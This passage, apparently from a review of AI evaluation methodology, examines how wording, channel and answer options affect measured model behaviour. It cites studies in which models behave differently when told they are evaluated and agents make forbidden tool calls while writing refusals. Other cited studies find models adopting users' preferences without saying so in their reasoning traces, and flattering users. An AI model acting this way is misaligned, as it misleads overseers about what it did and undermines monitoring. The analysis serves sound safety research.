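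For most models and most Big Five items, the artefact share was above 50%. It tended to be lower in the larger models, but some items exceeded 50% even at 14 billion parameters. On the Dark Triad, the median item's artefact share was between 80% and 100% in most models.

In the invented example, the artefacts' share exceeds 50% because four artefacts are added together, even though the persona matters more than any other single part of the prompt. The share also depends on the personas. They came from a general-purpose dataset, and the one printed in the paper covers street photography, yoga and late-night coding, which have little bearing on narcissism. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that personas with so little relevant detail could make the artefacts look more dominant. Five personas with starkly different characters would probably have produced lower shares with the same models and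 wordings.

Low sensitivity can be misleading too. The smallest Llama model's answers hardly changed when some parts of the prompt changed, but the persona explained almost none of the variation in them either. Schwager and colleagues conclude that the model had failed to process the text. A model that ignores a persona won't change its answers when someone paraphrases that persona. Before calling a model robust to rewording, a tester therefore needs evidence that its answers do change when the meaning changes.

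The experiment covers only small open models with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so it cannot show whether leading proprietary models have the same problem. It also reads probabilities at the point where the answer should begin, and these can differ from what the model would write. Hua and colleagues blamed this kind of rigid scoring for much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. Many of the models gave 10% or more of their probability to text that was not one of the options, but Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B gave only 0.1% and 2.2%, and their answers still moved by about 0.6 of a point. Badly formatted answers therefore cannot explain those two results, though a mismatch between probabilities and written answers still could.

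### Phrasing and sycophancy

Phrasing also affects how readily much larger models agree with their users, which is more clearly relevant to safety than small models' personality scores. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, started with 40 yes/no questions that have no clear answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. A language model rewrote each question as ten non-questions, which varied in certainty (a plain statement, "I believe", "I am convinced"), in who held the view ("I" or "the user") and in whether the claim was affirmed or denied. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts ten times each, and two grader models scored every reply from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

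Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Replies to non-questions scored higher, by 24 percentage points according to Dubois and colleagues. Statements worded as beliefs drew more sycophancy than plain statements, and those worded as convictions drew slightly more than beliefs. "I believe" drew more than "the user believes". Scores were low overall, with a median of 1 out of 15, so the usual contrast was between almost no sycophancy and a modest amount.

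A user who writes "I am convinced that X" states an opinion that a neutral question leaves out, so the prompts differ in content, although Dubois and colleagues describe them as matched and each set concerns one claim. A model can hardly agree too much with a user who has expressed no opinion, so part of the 24-point gap follows from how the researchers define sycophancy. Switching between "I believe" and "the user believes" is closer to a true rewording, and it had a much smaller effect.

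GPT-4o was the most sycophantic of the three models and GPT-5 the least, with a gap of 1.56 units on the log-odds scale of the statistical analysis. The two graders differed by 1.44 units when scoring the same replies, so the choice of grader mattered almost as much as the choice between these two models. The analysis adds up separate effects for phrasing, topic, model and grader, and treats the effect of phrasing as the same for every model. It therefore cannot show whether a different phrasing would have narrowed or reversed the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

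Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested exactly this kind of dependence on 106 models. The prompts concern 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and the model may answer only yes or no. Parikh asked a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") and a leading one ("Luna is the better choice, right?"), and measured how much more often the model said yes to the leading one. Each option in a decision had its turn as the user's favourite, so a model's own taste in cat names cancels out. Parikh then repeated everything with two other ways of putting the question:

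| How the neutral question is put | Yes to neutral question | Yes to "right?" | Average effect of "right?" (points) | Models that agree significantly less / more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | −7.1 | 35 / 8 |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | −1.4 | 14 / 12 |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | −17.0 | 81 / 0 |

A researcher could plausibly have picked any of these as the neutral baseline. With the first, newer models in most families resist the leading question more than older ones, which looks like progress against sycophancy. With the third, models of every generation resist it, and there is no significant trend. Results for single models change too. "Right?" raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreement by 4 points in the first row and by 29 in the second.

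The models' relative positions were more stable. Their effects correlated at 0.79 between the first two rows and at 0.56 between the first and third. A tester could therefore say with some confidence that one model resists "right?" more than another, but could not say whether either is sycophantic in absolute terms.

The three versions are not strict paraphrases, and Parikh does not claim they are. A person can think Luna is a good name without thinking it better than Willow, so it is easier to say yes to "Should I go with Luna?" This is why the neutral rate rises to 71%. Agreement with "right?" also rises, but only by about 6 points for every 10 in the neutral rate, so agreement minus the neutral rate becomes more negative. Any sycophancy score that subtracts a neutral baseline has this weakness.

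Changing "right?" to "maybe?" raised agreement by 21 to 30 points on average, whichever way the question was put, and this comparison does not involve the baseline. Even here, some of the effect may come from a change of meaning, because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can be read as asking only whether Luna might be better.

Parikh found that models agree less with the more confident tag, which seems to contradict Dubois and colleagues' finding that sycophancy increases as users express more certainty. Grammar partly explains the difference. When Parikh dropped the tag and had the user express the same preference by saying "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models, including those that resisted "right?" most strongly. Many recent models would therefore look resistant to pressure on a benchmark built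 on tag questions, though almost all would look susceptible on one built on stated decisions.

### Prompts that look like tests

Evaluators worry that models behave better when a prompt looks like a test. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026), a single-author draft report, investigated this with 32,170 model responses. One experiment used prompts that people had labelled as either evaluation prompts or ordinary requests. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused the evaluation prompts 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points more often than the ordinary requests. The difference remained statistically significant for five of them after correction for multiple tests.

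No request appears in the collection both as a test and as an ordinary message, so the two groups may differ in topic, length, format and how dangerous the request is, as well as in wording. A model that refused more of the evaluation prompts may have done so because more of them deserved refusal, rather than because they were worded like tests. Jonnalagadda therefore presents the label as a predictor of refusals and not as their cause.

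A fairer experiment keeps the request unchanged and adds a cue. Jonnalagadda did this by telling the model, in a system prompt note, that this was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review its reply and compare it with its behaviour in deployment. On 297 prompts about safety and alignment, the note lowered Opus 4.7's refusal rate by 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 10.4) and raised Qwen3-235B's by 5.4 (1.4 to 9.4). The other four models showed no detectable change.

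The accompanying post, *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, opens with much larger figures, a fall of 34 points for Opus and a rise of 22 for Qwen3. They come from an earlier experiment, and only from prompts on which the model's visible reasoning never mentioned being evaluated, with or without the note. Choosing prompts by what the model wrote after reading the note can distort the comparison, so the later, smaller estimates are the better guide. In a separate run on 125 safety prompts without this selection, Opus's refusal rate did not change, with an interval from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 13.

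The note contains three claims, which could have opposing effects. Being told about reviewers might make a model more careful, while the mention of deployment might encourage it to answer as usual. Jonnalagadda therefore tested each clause alone on all six models. None of the 18 effects was statistically significant after correction. For Opus and Qwen3, the three separate estimates added up to roughly the effect of the full note, which is consistent with each clause contributing a little. This evidence is weak because a third of a 6-point effect is only 2 points, and the intervals for the full note already extend about 4 points either way. Jonnalagadda also tested no pairs of clauses and only one phrasing of each clause, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a clause's meaning from the effect of its wording.

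*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses a tighter contrast. Its five system prompts begin with the same sentence and differ only in an added note. Two of the notes tell the model that its responses are logged, and one of these adds that an AI safety team will review them, without using the words "test", "evaluation" or "benchmark". A difference between these two conditions cannot come from the request or the mention of logging. Such results have to be reported separately for each model, because Opus's fall and Qwen3's rise average to a change of less than one point.

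## Channel: text, tool calls and the route to the model

Jonnalagadda told models about the safety reviewers in a system prompt. The same sentences could have come from the user, or from a document that the model opened with a tool, and the models might then have reacted differently. That would be an effect of the channel, which has three parts:

- The *input channel* is how information reaches the model, for example in a system prompt, a typed message, a recording or the result of a tool call.
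- The *reply channel* is how the model responds: in writing, in speech or by calling a tool. An agent that can send the same command through the Model Context Protocol or a command line has two reply channels.
- The *product route* is the app or API that carries the exchange.

Switching from typing in a chat app to using its voice mode changes the input and reply channels, and often the product route too. Spoken replies also tend to be shorter, and the voice mode may have its own system prompt, which users cannot see, and may allow the model less reasoning. Switching between other channels can also change the register, or style of language, because a tool usually returns text that looks like a record, while a user writes in ordinary sentences. The order of the prompt can change as well, since a system prompt comes before the question and a user may add a remark after it.

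Any of these accompanying changes could alter the model's behaviour even if the channel itself had no effect. A tester therefore needs a *matched control*, an extra condition that makes one of these changes but keeps the channel the same. For instance, to find out whether voice replies omit a warning only because they are short, the tester could ask for equally short replies in text.

### Refusing in text and acting through a tool

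People who deploy agents want to know whether a model that refuses a request in words will also refrain from carrying it out. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models roles such as school administrator and legal researcher, with simulated tools that could access private records. Users asked for records they had no right to see, mostly using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. The study produced 17,420 usable runs, including some legitimate requests for comparison.

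Each model ran under three different system prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use its tools to help the user. The safety prompt added that it should check whether each action was authorised and, if it refused, explain why instead of calling tools. The tool-encouraging prompt told it to call the relevant tools first and use them proactively.

Cartagena and Teixeira recorded whether the model attempted any forbidden tool call and whether its final written reply was a refusal that revealed none of the private data. A run with both is a "GAP" case. The table gives percentages of the roughly 750 illegitimate requests per model and prompt.

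| Model | No forbidden call: neutral / safety / tool-encouraging | GAP cases: neutral / safety / tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 / 95 / 74 | 2 / 1 / 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 / 73 / 16 | 21 / 7 / 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 / 57 / 24 | 4 / 5 / 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 / 38 / 50 | 4 / 7 / 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 / 64 / 25 | 8 / 6 / 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 / 60 / 15 | 7 / 4 / 8 |

Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%), compared with 7.2% for Claude. Even under the safety prompt, 219 GAP cases remained across the six models, about 5% of the runs. A written refusal is therefore poor evidence that an agent has done nothing wrong.

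The experiment does not show that a change of channel makes a model less safe. The refusals and the tool calls come from the same runs, and no model faced these requests without tools, so it is unknown how often the models would have refused in an ordinary chat. The written reply that counts comes after all the tool calls, so a model may have fetched a record, seen what it contained and then declined to pass it on. In a real system the forbidden query would still have gone through, but this is a different failure from announcing a refusal and then acting anyway.

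Some of the refusals may also be reports that a call was blocked. In a third of the runs, software stopped forbidden calls and removed private data from the tools' output. A model that tried to open a record, was blocked and wrote that it could not help would count as a GAP case. The percentages in the table imply about 1,000 GAP cases, and Cartagena and Teixeira count 511 in the runs without blocking, so the runs with blocking supplied about half. The 79.3% for GPT-5.2 includes the runs with blocking.

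The share of runs without a forbidden call is also hard to compare across models, because some models used the tools much less than others. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs and DeepSeek in 7%. Among runs with at least one call, the models' scores range from 11% to 24%, compared with 21% to 80% across all runs. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from following the rules better.

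That conclusion may be too harsh on Claude. Refusing an illegitimate request without using the tools is usually the right response, and the adjustment removes those runs. A better check would be how often each model used its tools for legitimate requests. If Claude readily used them there, then not using them for illegitimate requests was a form of refusal.

DeepSeek is the clearer case of tool use distorting a safety score. The tool-encouraging prompt oddly cut its average number of calls from 3.4 to 1.8 per run, and its score rose from 21% to 50%. GPT-5.2 leads DeepSeek by 35 points under the safety prompt but trails it by 34 under the tool-encouraging one. This is a crossing interaction, though the two system prompts differ in their instructions, not just their wording.

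Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesise that models write text and choose tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training mainly affects the text. They did not look inside the models to test this. The separation cannot be complete, because the safety prompt reduced forbidden calls in every model by 15 to 42 percentage points.

### The same request with and without tools

To measure the effect of the reply channel, a researcher has to give the model the same request with and without tools. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) did this in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, using Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get round this. Each model received the same prompts in three roles: a chatbot without tools, an agent whose forbidden transfers went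 through, and an agent whose forbidden transfers the bank blocked. With 50 prompts of each of five types, this made 1,500 runs, all at temperature 0.

The table shows the percentage of runs with a violation. "Ambiguity" prompts describe the transfer as something else, such as an internal correction. "Complexity" prompts require arithmetic, "authority" prompts claim administrative approval, and "utility" prompts describe an emergency.

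| Prompt type | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 85 | 0 | 76 |
| Complexity | 0 | 82 | 18 | 57 |
| Authority | 0 | 44 | 2 | 26 |
| Utility | 0 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

According to the paper's abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but only Llama did. For Mistral, tools did not change the violation rate on baseline or utility prompts but changed it greatly on ambiguity prompts, so an average over the five prompt types would hide this variation.

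The larger problem is that the two conditions define a violation differently. Without tools it is advice that breaks the rules, while with tools it is a forbidden transfer that the model attempts or completes. A chatbot cannot attempt a transfer, so some of the jump from 0 to 85% may come from this difference in definition. Yu and colleagues could have avoided this by asking the chatbot to list the exact transfers it would make and judging them by the same rule as the agent's transfers. A real change in behaviour is still plausible because Llama gave no rule-breaking advice as a chatbot. Chen and colleagues also found a similar split in GLM, which blocked many unsafe calls as an evaluator but made almost all of them as an agent.

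Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of complexity runs but completed them in 41%. They conclude that blocking hides many attempts, but the 41% comes from the version of the bank that let violations through, so blocking cannot have caused the difference. The model was supposed to receive the same information in both versions, so the gap remains unexplained.

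### A preference in a user message or a tool return

Agents get much of their information from tools, so researchers have also begun to compare input channels. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its answer. Safety researchers hope to monitor agents by reading these traces, but this works less well if a model tailors its answer to a user's preferences without saying so in the trace.

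Gema and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on 100 scenarios in which a user asks about a contested issue. In one, the user wants to know what to say at a county meeting about resettling refugees. A cue shows which side the user favours, either in a short summary or in raw material such as old messages. The researchers put exactly the same cue either at the end of the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They wrote the tool call themselves, so the model never had to decide whether to make it.

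Their main measure, *unverbalised adoption*, is the share of responses in which the answer follows the preference but the trace never states an intention to do so:

unverbalised adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace states the intention)

If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those answers have traces that contain an acknowledgement of this, unverbalised adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. In the actual results, unverbalised adoption was higher for tool returns than for user messages in all 15 models, by 0.03 to 0.21.

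Register is one possible explanation, because a user who describes her own politics in a message sounds different from a stored profile, and models might comment on her description more readily wherever it appeared. Gema and colleagues therefore included a register-matched control, which keeps the summary in the user's message but puts it inside profile tags, as if an app had retrieved it from memory. The tool return still produced more unverbalised adoption than this control in 14 of the 15 models, with differences ranging from +0.036 in GLM 5.2 to +0.229 in Qwen 3.5-4B. In the remaining model, Gemma 4-E4B, the difference was −0.001 (95% interval −0.013 to 0.013).

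The control shows that the contrast between a casual self-description and a structured profile is not the whole explanation. Three other differences remain: the cue is labelled as a tool message instead of a user message, it follows a tool call, and each model has its own format for tool results. A further control could keep the cue in the user's message and add the result of an unrelated tool call. If unverbalised adoption also rose there, the presence of a tool call would matter more than the location of the cue.

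The scoring may also have affected the results. The language model that judged the traces could see which condition each one came from, so it may have applied a stricter standard to one channel. A second judge from another company confirmed the main findings, but it had the same instructions and the same information about the conditions.

Two other results show that an unmatched comparison could exaggerate the gap. Replacing a summary with raw material raised unverbalised adoption by about 0.05 on average in both channels, so comparing a user stating her views with an agent reading her inbox would have added that increase to the apparent effect of the channel. On both GPT-OSS models, more reasoning effort reduced unverbalised adoption in every condition, so comparing a high-effort chat with a low-effort agent would also have inflated the gap. At equal effort, tool returns still had the higher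 rate of unverbalised adoption in every model with an adjustable setting.

The gap between channels can also shrink because results in the better channel get worse. Gema and colleagues used a system prompt to ask models to name the source of every relevant piece of information. The prompt narrowed the gap in seven models, but in four of them mainly by increasing unverbalised adoption for user messages. Reports should therefore give the rate in each channel as well as the difference.

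### Position and speaker

Gema and colleagues placed the cue after the question in both channels. Comparisons of system prompts with user messages often change the text's position as well as its channel, because a system prompt comes before the question. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, separated the two changes using 300 multiple-choice questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in all seven screening attempts. Ni put a note in one of three places. The note recommended a wrong answer, either alone or with a persuasive false argument. The table shows how often the model then answered wrongly. Without a note, it did so 1% of the time.

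| Note | System message, before the question | User message, before the question | User message, after the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 11% | 14% | 22% |
| Wrong answer with false argument | 62% | 67% | 40% |

Moving the note from the system message to the start of the user message changed the channel but kept the note before the question. This raised the error rate by only 3.4 points for the bare note and 5.6 points for the note with an argument. Moving the note within the user message, from before the question to after the options, changed both error rates by more, raising one and lowering the other.

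Someone who compared only the first and last columns, the usual comparison of a system prompt with a user's remark, would conclude from the bare notes that the model trusts users more than the system prompt, by 11 points. With arguments, they would conclude that it trusts the system prompt more, by 21 or 22 points. Most of the difference in both cases would be due to position.

Ni also varied who the note was said to come from. Attributing it to the session's organiser or a professor instead of another participant raised the error rate by about 10 points for the bare note and about 25 points for the note with the argument. The choice between organiser and professor changed the rate by less than two points. These labels change the note's content rather than its channel, but they matter when comparing channels because a system prompt normally comes from whoever runs the service. If a study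 changes the apparent author along with the channel, its result will include this effect.

When Ni repeated the experiment with an independently written prompt, the argument again did over 20 points more harm when it came before the question than after it. But for the bare note, position made a difference of only about 2 points, no more than the channel had made with the original prompt. The large effect of position is therefore well supported for arguments, but for simple assertions it depends on the prompt's wording. Ni tested only one model and did not test tool returns. The results show how to separate channel from position, but they cannot explain the gap that Gema and colleagues found, where the cue came after the question both times.

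### The same story by API, voice app and text app

Comparing finished products changes far more than one message. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined whether people in distress get the same protective advice when they speak as when they type. They used a single story, in which the speaker has quarrelled with someone over a bottle of perfume, been pushed downstairs and hit their head. Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok each received it 30 times through an API in its spoken form, 30 times through a consumer voice app and 30 times through a text app. The researchers added no system prompt of their own.

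Coders checked each reply for five kinds of protective response. The table covers two of them, showing how many replies out of 30 told the user to get medical care and how many asked about the user's current safety or condition.

| Provider's model | Told to get medical care: API / voice / text | Asked about safety: API / voice / text | Median words: API / voice / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 / 25 / 30 | 0 / 22 / 23 | 276 / 76 / 217 |
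| Gemini | 30 / 25 / 30 | 0 / 8 / 28 | 45 / 44 / 404 |
| GPT | 30 / 21 / 30 | 0 / 15 / 4 | 84 / 113 / 118 |
| Grok | 30 / 10 / 30 | 0 / 4 / 0 | 106 / 42 / 388 |

All four voice apps left out the medical advice in some runs, although it appeared in every run through the text apps and the API. Three of the four gave much shorter replies by voice than in the text app, so there may not have been room for the advice. Lee and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that length fully explains the omissions. GPT's median reply was about as long by voice as in text, yet nine voice replies lacked the advice. Gemini's median reply was about as long by voice as through the API, yet five voice replies lacked it.

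The GPT comparison is weaker than the similar medians suggest, because the reply lengths were spread very differently. GPT's voice replies ranged from 16 to 231 words, and those without the advice had a median of 26. Its text replies all had at least 95 words. Most of the omissions therefore came in replies far shorter than any from the text app, as one would expect if length did matter.

Gemini provides better evidence because its API replies all included the advice in only 25 to 54 words, while the voice replies that omitted it had a median of 34 words. A reply of that length has room for a sentence about seeing a doctor, so lack of space cannot explain every omission. It may explain many of Grok's, whose voice replies were about a ninth as long as its text replies.

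Other causes of the omissions are harder to establish. The API and the apps used different models. For example, Gemini's API runs used 3.1 Flash-Lite and its app runs used 3.5 Flash, so the five missing pieces of advice could reflect a difference between those models. They could also be partly due to chance, since there were 30 runs per condition and the 95% intervals for the two rates (66–93% and 89–100%) overlap slightly.

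The same problem affects the comparison of safety questions. The API responses contained none, while all four providers' apps produced at least a few. For three providers, the model changed along with the route, so the route alone may not explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 5 answered in both settings, but Anthropic's API did not accept audio, so the researchers sent a transcript with measurements of pitch, loudness and pauses. Claude may have treated this as material to analyse rather than a request for help.

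GPT's results are also harder to interpret because the app runs used a task-oriented version of ChatGPT instead of the standard chat, and eight of the 30 API replies hit a length limit. The limit could have cut off a question at the end of those eight, although the 22 complete replies contained none either.

### When the system prompt is hidden

Even if the models had been identical, the apps would have had system prompts that the researchers could neither see nor hold fixed. The results can therefore support claims about the products but not about the weights, as with the app that came to hedge more on political questions. A charity deciding whether to recommend Grok's voice app to people who may be injured can use the app's result of 10 replies out of 30 without knowing the cause, though it would want to test more than one story first.

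A hidden instruction to give brief, conversational replies might be enough to remove the medical advice. Different instructions in each company's voice app could explain why Grok's count fell by 20 replies and Claude's by only five.

An outside tester can learn more about the model itself by using an API that accepts both speech and text. Sending a recording and its transcript to the same model, with the same system prompt and length limit, would isolate the input channel much better than comparing apps. The tester could then add an instruction to be brief and see whether the medical advice disappears. If it does, a similar hidden instruction is a plausible cause of the app's omissions, but the tester still would not know whether the app contains one.

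Published system prompts help with this last step. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, so a tester could give the API the same prompt the app was using on the day it was tested. If an app's prompt is secret, only the provider can switch between speech and text while keeping the model and the instructions fixed.

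## Options: which answers are offered, and in what order

Lee and colleagues let every model reply in its own words. Many benchmarks instead ask the model to choose from a list, and the design of that list can affect the result. Suppose a bias test mentions an old driver and a young driver and asks which of them was reckless, without saying how either drove. The tester has to settle four properties of the answer options:

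- *Membership* is which answers the list contains. If it contains only the two drivers, the model cannot say that there is no evidence.
- *Labels* are the symbols that stand for the answers, such as A and B or 1 and 2.
- *Order* is which answer comes first.
- *Resolution* is how finely the model can answer. It might have to name one driver, or it might rate each of them on a five-point scale or from 0 to 100.

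### Taking the options away

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds make models less safe. Six models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, answered 2,617 prompts from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 62,808 responses. Two scaffolds changed the share of safe responses by less than one percentage point. In the third, called map-reduce, the model splits a task into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call and combines the answers. This scaffold lowered the share from 72.8% to 65.5%.

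Gringras traced the calls and found that at most 4% of those handling the sub-questions had received the answer options. The loss might therefore have come from the missing options and not from the scaffold. To test this, Gringras put 220 questions to five of the models (all but Google's Gemini 3 Pro), both as multiple choice and as open-ended questions. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on BBQ, the social bias test, and on a sycophancy test.

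| Model | Bias: with options | Bias: without | Sycophancy: with options | Sycophancy: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.2 | 100.0 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.3 | 99.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86.7 | 100.0 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 83.3 | 99.2 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.5 | 97.5 | 15.0 | 29.3 |
| All five | 83.0 | 99.2 | 33.7 | 53.3 |

On the bias test, the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 8.4 points with listed options to 2.5 with open questions. The list of options may have created differences that the models would not otherwise show. But the open questions may also have hidden real differences, because scores this close to 100% leave little room for them.

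On the sycophancy test, GPT-5.2 led Opus by 15 points when answer options were offered and trailed it by 15 when they were not. This reversal of the top two models is a crossing interaction between model and answer format.

### What the change of format changed

Gringras attributes the bias result to multiple choice sometimes forcing a model to pick someone, while open questions let it admit that it cannot tell. About three quarters of the gap did come from questions whose passage gives no evidence either way. However, BBQ's options include an "unknown" answer, so the models could decline in both formats. Removing the options may have helped instead because the models no longer saw the stereotyped answer.

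The explanation fits the sycophancy test better. That test offered only two answers, agreeing with the user's opinion or not, whereas an open reply could also weigh both sides. In an audit of 20 open replies that had counted as non-sycophantic, five gave a balanced analysis and two hedged diplomatically, neither of which was an option on the list.

The scoring method changed along with the options. A program read the letters in the multiple-choice replies, while a language model judged the open ones, and a lenient judge would have inflated the gap. Gringras had a second model re-score 200 open replies and found the original judge about 4 points more lenient. Gringras says that correcting for this would strengthen the finding, but it would lower the scores for open replies and so narrow the gap. Still, 4 points could explain only a small part of a 16- or 20-point gap, and the two judges agreed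 on 98% of the bias replies.

Two comparison tests also suggest that the judge is not lenient in general. When the options were removed, scores fell by 1 point on questions about AI and by 9 points on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark. Several other checks are weaker than they sound. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, carried out both the audit of 20 sycophancy replies and another audit that the paper elsewhere calls an expert manual audit.

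A small experiment came closer to testing membership alone. Gringras took ten bias questions that had led to biased choices when options were listed and asked them as open questions, this time telling the model to name one of the people. GPT-5.2 still gave a safe answer to eight of the ten, and DeepSeek to only four. DeepSeek's perfect score on the ordinary open questions may therefore depend on its freedom to decline, though ten questions are too few to estimate how much.

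### Missing options or a harmful scaffold

Gringras also ran the 220 questions through map-reduce in both formats to measure the scaffold's effect with the format held fixed. The effect was typically below 2 points, and Gringras concludes that the scaffold itself did almost no harm.

A more direct test used multiple-choice questions from BBQ and the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA, and passed the answer options to every call in the map-reduce scaffold. The table shows the percentage of safe answers.

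| Model | No scaffold | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 75.0 | 87.5 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.2 | 67.7 | 73.5 | 40% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 79.5 | 61.5 | 74.5 | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3 | 45.9 | 65.5 | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.3 | 69.3 | 66.0 | – |

Map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 14 points, and restoring the answer options recovered 12.5 of them (89%). Opus is one of three models in which the missing options explain most of the loss. In GPT-5.2, more than half of the loss remained after the options were restored, and Llama scored even lower with them. These results suggest that most of the loss came from the missing options and some came from splitting up the task. They are hard to reconcile with the claim that the scaffold has almost no effect once the format is fixed.

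Open questions raised scores on the bias test, but losing the options in map-reduce runs lowered them. Unlike an open question, a map-reduce run still had to end with a letter. The calls that did the reasoning did not include the option list, and the last call had to match their answers to one of the options.

Gringras also estimated a *generalisability coefficient*, the share of the variation in scores that would reappear under a fresh set of measurement conditions. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the models' overall safety scores are perfectly reliable across benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate was 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.752. The interval is wide because it comes from resampling only six models with replacement. Gringras correctly concludes in the abstract that reliability "cannot be distinguished from zero", but claims elsewhere that no consistent overall dimension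 of safety exists. An interval that reaches 0.752 does not support that claim. The coefficient comes from the main study, so it does not measure how reliable scores are across answer formats.

In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about the study, Gringras recommends that developers publish the scores from both formats side by side. That would have exposed the reversal between GPT-5.2 and Opus.

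### Adding a way to decline

Studies that keep the list and add one more answer better isolate the effect of which answers are offered, and that effect can be large. *Depth and Autonomy* (2025) asked a model to count pieces of evidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Without an explicit option to abstain, the model reported an average of 5.3 invented pieces over 50 runs, even though it could have answered 0. With that option, it reported none in all 50 runs.

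Models also pick an answer when every option is wrong. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), GPT-5-mini did so on 46.5% of one set of questions and Qwen3-8B on 40.3%. A warning that there might be no valid option reduced this behaviour but did not end it in any model. A choice from a closed list is therefore weak evidence that the model would have given that answer without the list.

Adding a neutral or "can't answer" option seems to affect how often a model commits to an answer more than which answer it prefers. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a neutral answer to several bias tests. Models chose it, but the measured bias rarely changed by more than 5 percentage points. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) examined which sources models favour when two conflict. Adding "Can't be answered" to the options did not change how 11 of 13 models ranked the sources.

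These findings are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose models A and B both blame the old driver 60% of the time when they have to blame someone. The tester then adds "can't tell" as an option. A chooses it 90% of the time and B 10%, and when they do blame someone, both still blame the old driver 60% of the time. A now blames him in 6% of all replies and B in 54%. This difference was not visible with the original options, and it would not be visible in a report that gave only the 60–40 split. Testers should therefore report how often a model declines to answer separately from what it prefers when it answers.

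In tests of agents, the options are actions. Chen and colleagues found that agents can behave differently when they can do something other than make the proposed call or stop.

### Labels, order and counterbalancing

A model may favour a label or a place in the list whatever the answer there says. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They asked each question with its answers in many different orders and calculated

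A-bias = average probability of choosing "A" − 1 / number of answers

When a two-answer question is asked in both orders, a model that attends only to content chooses "A" half the time, because each answer is labelled "A" in one of the two orders. Such a model has an A-bias of zero. All 43 models tested had a substantial A-bias, which was strongest in the smaller ones. Reversing the answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2 seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too few.

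In an ordinary list, "A" is also the first answer, so a preference for it could come from its label or its position. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the two by moving "A" to random places in the list, and the bias towards "A" remained. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites later experiments by Zheng and colleagues, who also attribute the preference to the labels rather than the order. This is consistent with the effects of option symbols found by Schwager and colleagues and by Parupudi.

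The usual remedy is *counterbalancing*, which means presenting each answer equally often under every label and averaging the results. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this, models without instruction tuning split their answers almost evenly on every question. The apparent demographic differences among these models had come mostly from labels and order. Instruction-tuned models still varied more from question to question.

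### When counterbalancing makes a fixed answer look neutral

Counterbalancing can also mislead. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas, such as whether to put fairness or the total benefit first. The models had to reply with A or B, with 20 draws per dilemma in each order of the options.

On the dilemma about fairness, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 40 draws. The table compares this result with two invented models. It shows how many of the 20 draws in each order went to the side I will call fairness.

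| Model | Fairness labelled A | Fairness labelled B | Average | Difference between orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, always "B" | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.50 | 100 points |
| Invented neutral model | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0 points |
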